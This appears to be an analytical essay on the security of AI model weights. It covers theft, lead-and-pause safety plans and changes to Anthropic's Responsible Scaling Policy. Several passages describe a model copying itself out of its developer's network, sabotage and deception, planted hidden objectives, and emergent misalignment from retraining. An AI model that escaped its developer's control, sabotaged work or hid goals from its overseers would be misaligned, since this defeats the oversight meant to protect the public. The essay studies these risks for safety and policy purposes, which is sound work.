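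A model's escape can also lead to its theft, or the reverse. Anthropic notes that criminals could steal a model that had copied itself to a poorly protected server, even if the model achieved nothing there. A stolen model might also copy itself out of the thief's network, and Anthropic's evidence about how hard it is to leave Anthropic's network would not apply there.

### Claude Gov as a test case

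A stolen model would run beyond its developer's monitoring, and so does Claude Gov, which customers use with Anthropic's permission. In February 2026 the main version was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly retrained to refuse fewer requests in classified government work.

Anthropic tested this variant and found that it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. But Anthropic found little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage, and saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage by the model. The tests were limited to behaviour and, because of technical constraints, used a somewhat simpler set-up than those for Anthropic's main models.

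Anthropic cannot monitor Claude Gov the way it monitors its own staff's use of Claude, because its automatic monitors do not cover outside customers and it says it has limited visibility into government use. For the pathway about government decisions, it therefore gives monitoring little weight and relies mainly on its argument that the model has no tendency to sabotage. It adds that governments adopt new technology cautiously and would give the model limited power.

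The argument can therefore hold without the developer's monitoring, but in this case it relies on other conditions that would not hold if someone stole the weights. Anthropic did the retraining itself, so it knows what changed. It tested the retrained weights instead of relying on the results for the original. It also knows who the customer is, and a government that caught its AI system distorting advice would want Anthropic to fix it.

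The argument requires someone competent to test each altered version of the model, and someone able and willing to act if it misbehaves. An authorised host can meet both conditions, so not every copy has to run on the developer's own servers. A thief could in principle meet them too, but the developer couldn't know this and so couldn't use it as evidence in a safety argument.

Anthropic says that even when the customer is an authorised government, knowing little about how it will use a model makes realistic testing harder. This makes Anthropic less confident that it would catch a hidden behaviour planted by an adversary. Sonnet 4.5 was also less capable than Anthropic's best models at the time, which limited the harm it could do. The same argument would be weaker for a government version of Mythos 5.1.

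### Whether a well-aligned model stays well aligned when stolen

A natural reply is that stealing a model does not change its values. If Anthropic has trained Claude to be honest and avoid harm, a stolen copy has those values too. It may refuse to help the thief, and being run somewhere else should not make it start plotting against people.

Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, covers stolen weights in the version published in January 2026. The constitution says that if Claude has strong evidence that the people directing it have no legitimate authority, for example because someone has stolen its weights, it should withdraw its help, stop obeying by default, become passive, and avoid influencing events. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, try to escape, or resist being retrained or shut down.

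#### A thief who does not retrain the model

Some thieves will not be able to retrain a frontier model, and others will not bother because the model already does most of what they want. In both cases, the thieves will be using the same weights that Anthropic tested, so the evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals still applies. The model will also refuse some openly harmful requests.

The instruction to become passive is less reliable, because it depends on Claude detecting that it has been stolen. The text a model receives on a thief's server may look the same as text from a customer. Anthropic also cannot simply have Claude stop work whenever a user claims to have stolen it, because anyone could then disable it for legitimate customers by making that claim.

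Recent evidence suggests that Claude is not especially good at judging its own situation. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A thief who gives the model ordinary tasks, such as writing software or analysing documents, might never give it a reason to check who is in charge. The good behaviour Anthropic trained into the model would then make it work reliably for the thief.

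The unaltered stolen copy may therefore be safe in the narrow sense that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative. Anthropic's sabotage reports address this conclusion, and much of the evidence for it still applies after a theft.

#### A thief who retrains the model

The constitution offers little protection against a thief who can retrain the model, because it instructs Claude not to resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model that resisted its trainers whenever it believed they lacked authority would be dangerous if it were mistaken, and harder for Anthropic to correct. But this instruction also means that the thief can train away Claude's passivity with little more effort than it takes to remove its other refusals.

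Anthropic's tests show what such retraining might do. For each production model, Anthropic makes a variant with reduced refusals to measure how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it. In these tests, the variant of Opus 4.6 rarely refused anything, even when instructed to. It was also significantly more willing to go along with prompts that said it had already copied its weights out. Measures of self-preservation, deception and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent models.

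These results, like those for Claude Gov, are mildly reassuring, because light retraining that makes a model more obedient doesn't seem to give it dangerous goals of its own. However, Anthropic's researchers did the retraining carefully, checked the results, and aimed only to reduce refusals. A thief might train the model much more heavily, for instance to make it better at hacking.

Heavier training could accidentally make the model misaligned. Anthropic describes emergent misalignment, in which training that rewards one kind of bad behaviour leads to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. A state that rewarded a stolen model for breaking into computers might also teach it to deceive its operators. Anthropic watches its training data for signs of this, but a state rushing to use a stolen model might not.

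A thief could also give the model harmful goals deliberately. To support its first claim, Anthropic points out that its researchers found it hard to build a model with a consistent hidden objective. They had to use heavy-handed methods and then train the model intensively to stop it from readily confessing. This is good evidence that such a model is unlikely to arise by accident. It is much weaker evidence that a thief couldn't give a model harmful goals, because the researchers eventually succeeded, and part of their difficulty was making the model keep its objective secret. A thief who wants a model to attack other people's computers does not need it to hide that aim from its owner.

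## Plans that spend a technical lead on safety

Anthropic's arguments about misalignment concern models that it has already built and tested. Nobody has comparable evidence for the much more capable models that may follow. Several people have proposed that a careful developer could get it by building a lead over its rivals, slowing down as its models approach dangerous capabilities, and using the time to make them safe before anyone less careful catches up. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this slowing down "capability restraint" and lists it, alongside safety research and risk evaluation, among the things that safe development depends on.

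The argument has four premises:

1. The developer is some months ahead of its less careful rivals.
2. It will recognise dangerous capabilities in time and stop improving its models.
3. A pause of a few months is long enough to make the models much safer.
4. No rival will reach the same capabilities during the pause.

Therefore the first models with these capabilities will be safe.

These plans depend on a lead because a careful developer that stopped now would face two problems. *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, says the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A developer that is far enough ahead can stop for a while without either problem.

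The fourth premise depends on the custody assumption, because a rival that would take nine months to build an equivalent model can catch up much sooner by copying the weights.

### What the best-known versions say about theft

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called a healthy American lead the "necessary buffer that gives us margin to get AI safety right". He also predicted that AI companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He worried about losing ideas as well as weights, and thought a spy could pick up secrets at a San Francisco party or through an office window.

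That period ended in mid-2026, and public evidence cannot show whether he was right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Stolen secrets could explain such a small gap, but so could distillation or good Chinese research.

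*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows the fictional US company OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. China gathers its AI chips in one enormous data centre, still falls behind in software, and steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. Later, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model is misaligned. By then the Chinese company is about two months behind, and those who want to continue cite this as a reason not to slow down. The theft therefore harms safety even though OpenBrain stays ahead, because it makes a pause look too risky.

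In a related story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leader is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. A Chinese company more than six months behind benefits from the same kind of theft, after spies inside the American companies report what the model can do. These scenarios are useful for working out the consequences of a theft, but they are not evidence that one will happen.

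In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans from A to D by how much will there is to slow AI development. Plan A relies on a strong international agreement. In Plan C, governments do little and the leading company uses its lead of a few months to work on safety. Theft of the model weights would probably damage Plan C more than Plan A, because the company cannot recover the lost months by getting its rivals to slow down.

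### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

Anthropic commits to such a plan in Appendix A of its policy, under the heading "Anthropic in the lead". The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

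The commitment does not mention theft directly, but the argument it requires has to follow the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which for models this capable include protecting the weights from theft by states. In principle, then, Anthropic should not end the delay if its argument about the model's security is weak, even if its argument about the model's behaviour is strong.

But the delay can also end when the lead does. If Anthropic learned that a state had stolen the weights, it might conclude that it no longer had a significant lead. Its promise to wait would then lapse just as an uncontrolled copy began running elsewhere. If Anthropic did not learn of the theft, it would keep waiting, believing it had months to spare. An intelligence service would try hard to hide the theft, since it would benefit more if Anthropic kept waiting than if it had been warned.

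Anthropic also promises in the appendix that if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match their standard and delay if it has to. A thief running a stolen copy without safeguards could not make such an argument, so this promise would also no longer apply if the thief counts as a competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. A theft would therefore not force it to resume, but the decision would depend on its judgement at a time of great pressure.

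### A nine-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival that improves its models equally fast. The developer stops all work on capabilities for six months and does alignment research instead. The rival gains six months, so the developer ends the pause three months ahead, as planned.

Now suppose the rival copies the weights on the first day of the pause and has them running a month later. The theft cuts the developer's lead from nine months to one. Because the developer has paused, the rival catches up after that month and is the only one building on the model for the other five, so it ends the pause five months ahead. If the developer had kept improving its models, it would have stayed about a month ahead.

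A thief with less computing power would make slower progress. Let *L* be the original lead, *P* the length of the pause and *d* the time needed to get the copy running, all in months. Let *s* be the rival's speed as a fraction of the developer's normal pace. The developer's lead at the end of the pause is then:

- without theft: *L* − *sP*
- with theft on the first day: −*s*(*P* − *d*)

| Rival's speed | Developer's position without theft | Developer's position after theft |
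|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | 3 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| One half | 6 months ahead | 2.5 months behind |
| One quarter | 7.5 months ahead | 1.25 months behind |
| One tenth | 8.4 months ahead | About two weeks behind |

Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the developer loses *L* − *sd* months to theft. With a nine-month lead and a one-month set-up time, the loss is between eight and nine months at every speed in the table. Slow and fast thieves both gain almost the whole lead, but a slow one can do less with it afterwards.

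The pause also helps a patient thief. Suppose limits on outgoing data mean it takes four months to smuggle out a copy of the weights. If the developer pauses during that time, the stolen model is still the best in the world when the copy is complete, whereas continued development would have made it out of date.

Pausing before training a dangerous model, rather than after, reduces this problem because the model's weights do not yet exist to be stolen. A thief would have to train such a model on its own chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

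### The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world may need to buy time, partly to develop security measures. It added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

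On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

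Anthropic is therefore using part of its lead to protect the rest, before the new weights exist. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. That is too short to make the company secure against states, since RAND's urgent recommendations alone would take about a year. Anthropic has somewhat longer than six weeks, though, because the new weights will not be worth much to a thief until training is well advanced.

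The delay will slow capabilities less than its length suggests, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot check. The delay could still improve security, depending on what Anthropic's staff fix before January.

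Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

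A waiting period is a short pause, so theft affects it much as it affects the longer pause in the worked example. A thief who needs a month to get a copy running gains no head start on a developer that waits 14 days. If the developer waits 60 to 90 days, the thief can start using the model for research one to two months before the developer does. Longer waits are better for safety in other respects, but they depend more on keeping the weights secure.

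#### Whether the lead is long enough anyway

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he believes US companies have over Chinese ones, so even with perfect security, the lead alone would not give them that much time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to keep export controls on China and coordinate with it on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

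Lifland is much less optimistic. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no existing lead can provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, the plan to spend a lead fails whether or not anyone steals the weights. Theft matters most if Amodei is right that a modest amount of extra time would help a great deal, because theft would take some of that time away.

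#### The price of better security

Better security also uses up some of the lead. According to the LessWrong post *Implications of the AI security gap*, researchers working under strong protections would have to wait for approval before running experiments or using certain tools, and would be limited in how much data they could take out of an experiment. If such rules slowed a developer's progress by a fifth for ten months, it would lose two months of its lead. That is a large loss, but much smaller than the eight months it would lose to theft in the worked example.

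Another possible drawback of better security is that it makes winning the race more attractive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead will not last, so winning is worth less. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. Even if the effect is real, poor security doesn't help a plan of this kind, because a developer that cannot keep its lead cannot spend it on safety.

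### Rivals that catch up without stealing weights

A sceptic might say that stealing weights adds little, because rivals are already catching up by other means. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based companies are distilling American frontier models. Anthropic's threat intelligence report from the same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm. The report's only case of misuse involving a model from Anthropic's strongest class, Fable or Mythos, was an illicit distillation. Anthropic counts a campaign as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts, which a rival could do without an enormous operation.

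Distillation does reduce what is left to steal, but only by shrinking the lead the plan depends on, which makes the whole plan less likely to work. If distillation had already cut the lead in the worked example from nine months to four, theft by an equally fast rival would shorten the lead by three months instead of eight. But the six-month pause would then fail even without theft, leaving the developer two months behind.

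It also applies least to the models that matter most here. A rival can distil a model only if it can get the model's outputs, and a developer that pauses near dangerous capabilities will probably keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. Distilling the public models would still help a rival, but would not give it what the internal model has learned since. To get that quickly, the rival would have to steal the weights or gain access to the developer's systems.

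Leaked methods threaten the lead more than stolen weights do, because research insights are, as RAND notes, far harder to contain. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If so, a rival that learned a developer's methods could overcome a large disadvantage in chips.

A rival that learned the developer's methods would still have to train its own model, which takes time and a great deal of computing power. Stolen weights would let it skip that work, but they become outdated once the developer starts improving its models again, whereas a good method can help with every later model. A lead could therefore disappear suddenly if weights are stolen, or gradually if methods leak. Better weight security prevents only the sudden loss, but that may be the more dangerous one during a pause of a few months.

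### What a thief can do with limited computing power

A thief also needs chips to turn a stolen model into a better one. If progress were proportional to computing power, a thief with only 7% of the developer's computing power would make about ten days' worth of progress in the last five months of the pause, so the developer would barely fall behind.

A thief with so few chips probably wouldn't get far ahead after a single theft, but a government that gathered its country's chips in one place might have much more than 7%. The Chinese data centre in *AI 2027* has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, as much as a leading US company has. Progress also depends on ideas and skilled researchers, and a stolen model that is good at AI research could supply some of both.

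Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. A state that stole a model but had too few chips to train a better one could still run many copies of it to break into computer systems, including those of the developer that had paused. Limited computing power therefore protects the developer's lead more than it protects the public from misuse.

It also protects the lead less as the pause gets longer. A thief working at 7% of the developer's normal pace would gain about four months of progress during a five-year pause, and would probably get many more chips in that time.

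## Promises to have the security when it is needed

A developer that plans to pause near dangerous capabilities needs its weights to be secure when it pauses, and the pause may still be some way off. A similar but more general defense of the present gap in security is that today's models are not dangerous enough for theft by a state to be catastrophic, and that developers will have stronger security by the time their models are that dangerous.

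Such a promise works only if the developer notices early enough that its models will soon need protection from states, and can build that protection in the time left. RAND thought its urgent recommendations alone would take about a year, and SL5 perhaps five years. If the security is late, the developer has to hold its models back until the security is ready, even while competitors carry on. If the developer would not wait, its promise is only a prediction that its security will be good enough.

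Anthropic's record is the best test of the argument because the company has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

### What Anthropic originally promised

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had tied specific model abilities to specific security standards.

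| What a model can do | Security standard | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | Most non-state attackers |
| Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | Most non-state attackers |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 | States |
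| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | States |

Anthropic also said that if a model needed ASL-3 security and did not have it, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

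Anthropic believed that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees. Its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding list from October 2024 of the measures the company had in mind. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, and only with a colleague's approval. Fake weights would act as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices.

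A company that followed these rules would not train a model that dramatically sped up AI progress until it could protect the weights from states. But Anthropic never worked out ASL-4 in detail, and it could change the policy whenever it chose.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote, narrowing the range of insiders that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all insiders working for a state, however unsophisticated, and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who had access to systems that process weights or could request it. ASL-3 still covered "basic" insiders, who had no such access. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision in its update log.

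Anthropic gave two reasons. First, a model that helps amateurs make weapons is most dangerous when many people can use it without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. Second, for models that automate research, Anthropic was concerned about a model sabotaging the company's work from within, which does not depend on theft.

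The first reason may be correct about which route is more likely. But if one employee published the weights, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this afterwards as it can with a jailbreak.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, and he thought the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. If so, he doubted that the company could keep out even organised criminals, because they often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but have less reason to complain about weak security once the company stops trying to prevent such theft.

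Greenblatt also rejected Anthropic's reasons. He argued that people might steal a valuable model for commercial use and let it spread, and someone could then use it for weapons. A model able to replace junior researchers could also speed up a less careful developer's work. And ASL-3 had to be good enough for every model below the next threshold, which he thought Anthropic might not reach until AI was making research about five times faster.

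The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. He also offered innocent explanations, for example that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell which is right. Either way, Anthropic lowered the requirement just as it was about to apply for the first time, and the argument from future security assumes that developers will not do this. Greenblatt thought the immediate danger was limited and that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

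### Whether cloud companies' staff are insiders

The same footnote was at the centre of a dispute six months later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's weights could be no more secure than the cloud companies that hold copies of them. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

- Customers can use Claude through many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just agreed to host it too. Copies of the weights must therefore be in ordinary data centres at all three companies.
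- Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 would protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, and it had made no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
- If a senior executive at one of these providers ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also alter the access logs.
- A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

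He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. In support, he cited an Anthropic report on what it would take to protect a model inside a data centre. Most of the measures in that report were not yet standard practice.

Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, but Habryka did not think this helped the company. The theft he described would not require new attacks built on zero-days. And if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, so would many other organisations, far more than ten in total.

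#### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. He later wrote to Habryka that the May change dealt with his concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because of the May change. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. His main concern about models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. To address that concern, he thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic thieves.

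Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible. If ASL-3 does not cover a cloud company's executives, Anthropic could apply it fully at that company and still have no protection against them. Whether it covers them depends on the meaning of "insider", which the two sides read differently.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Are cloud executives excluded from ASL-3? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
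| Only people who work for Anthropic and can reach systems that process weights | No | Anthropic must be able to stop a theft ordered by a cloud executive |
| Anyone, at any company, who can reach those systems | Yes | Anthropic keeps its promise, but the promise covers much less |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Only those with authorisation | Anthropic must be able to stop the rest |

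Habryka said everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insider" to mean the company's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that they expected the exclusion to cover 50–100 people, and that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky thought few of the people it covered worked outside Anthropic. He pointed to a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support a broader meaning of "insider".

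Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. This reading weakened his case, because hardly anyone at a cloud company is authorised to handle Claude's weights, so most of the executives Habryka worried about would be back in scope. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not confident.

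#### How serious the threat was

Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are guesses, and the second figure seems high, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would put its whole business at risk. Cloud companies also design their systems to resist their own staff. Amazon, for example, says its servers give employees no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps when it reviewed the design. But an attacker who can open up the hardware, like the one Habryka described, is much harder to stop.

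Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He did not think the company had been especially reckless, but he wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He was largely right to question this. Two people at Anthropic who knew the policy well defended it using a meaning of "insider" that most outside readers had not seen in it. Someone who used the published policy as evidence in a safety argument would have believed that it covered a group of attackers that Anthropic thought it had excluded.

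Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but that the dispute had made him doubt whether such detailed commitments were a good idea. That version no longer listed the attackers that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic put the list in its risk reports instead, where it still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to wait

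Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It made security against states a recommendation. The company would no longer have to stop if it could not provide that security, except in some situations that depend on its competitors.

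Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement on the same day. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that it had struggled to persuade others that they needed to act because tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed the policy's thresholds. It also said that the protections it had promised for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

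RAND's judgement concerned only SL5, so it does not show that Anthropic would have been unable to keep its minimum promise. That promise was ASL-4, which Anthropic had described only as protection against theft by states, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. SL4 would still have been very hard to reach quickly, since RAND thought in 2024 that some of the necessary hardware was not ready. Anthropic had also expected that the most capable models might need more than ASL-4.

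Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but had decided that this would go against the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for this, because if it had quietly written a weak standard and then met it, outsiders would have found it harder to see that it had given up on stopping state attackers. A pause by one developer also might not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on.

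Mowshowitz (2026), in the two-part *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much more critical. He pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, had argued for the new version and considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz concluded that the company now had almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but "they decide what is a good argument".

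Mowshowitz's objection applies directly to the custody assumption. Under the old rule, Anthropic could not proceed without the required security, however good the rest of its safety argument was. It now weighs security along with everything else, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the result is good enough. They may decide well, but a reader who wants to rely on future security has to trust their judgement, because the policy generally does not prevent them from going ahead.

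Anthropic now publishes goals in place of the old requirements and reports on its progress, and it has met some goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to find at least as many serious weaknesses in the company's biology filters as hundreds of outside testers could. Public goals can therefore lead to real work, but this one addressed misuse by customers and does not protect the weights from theft.

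### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, names a point at which Anthropic thinks AI developers should have security against states. That point comes if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also comes if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

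Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

#### What the policy asks for at this point

Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends controls on the developer's own people, up to and including the chief executive, which would cover the insiders that ASL-3 leaves out.

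Even SL4 may be too low for this purpose. It covers only standard operations by states, and a model that could double the speed of AI progress would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the security level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who have not joined a credible safety agreement.

Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its own plans at this threshold include researching new forms of security, keeping central records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It will also publish its progress and have at least one outside expert review it. None of these plans commits Anthropic to reaching a particular level of security by a particular date.

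#### How Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold

The decision appeared in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", though it had not observed the doubling in its current models.

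A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. As Zinner notes, this is consistent with the filing. The earlier judgement was about one model, and the later one was about where the company's research was heading.

Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count. Security takes a long time to build, so a developer needs the earliest possible warning, and test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date. Anthropic also removed forecasts about future models from what METR was allowed to publish, saying they could help other developers speed up.

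METR's work shows how hard the threshold is to recognise, even with good access. Anthropic had said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

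Anthropic has also changed the definition more than once. In February it referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In July it decided that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It had reasons for these changes, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But if experts with private data can disagree by several months about whether a company has reached the threshold, the company cannot safely wait until then to start a year's security work.

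#### What changed afterwards

Version 3.4 was still the newest version of the policy on Anthropic's (2026) page, last updated on 2 December, so the company still recommends SL4 for developers in its position without committing to reach it. The assessments published two days later put the company at or just below SL3. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would report further.

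The old policy would have had a much greater effect. In 2025, it required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and Anthropic would have had to describe that security before training one. The old and new thresholds differ, and Anthropic does not think any current model has crossed the new one, so the old rule might not have applied to Mythos 5.2. But it could well have stopped Anthropic from training the models it now expects.

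The two promises to delay that remain in the policy probably don't help either. One applies when Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that meets the threshold, which it is unlikely to get while other American companies are close behind. The other applies when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. This condition probably isn't met, because Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer can keep states out.

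Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Better weight security would not answer this objection to the whole direction of Anthropic's research, though it would reduce one of the dangers of building such AI first.

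The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is its six-week delay of its next frontier model to address security, which Johnson reported on 30 November. No rule required the delay, so a company can wait without having committed to do so. But Amodei's test for ending the delay is whether the company is satisfied with its progress, not whether it has reached a particular level of security.

### What other companies and the law require

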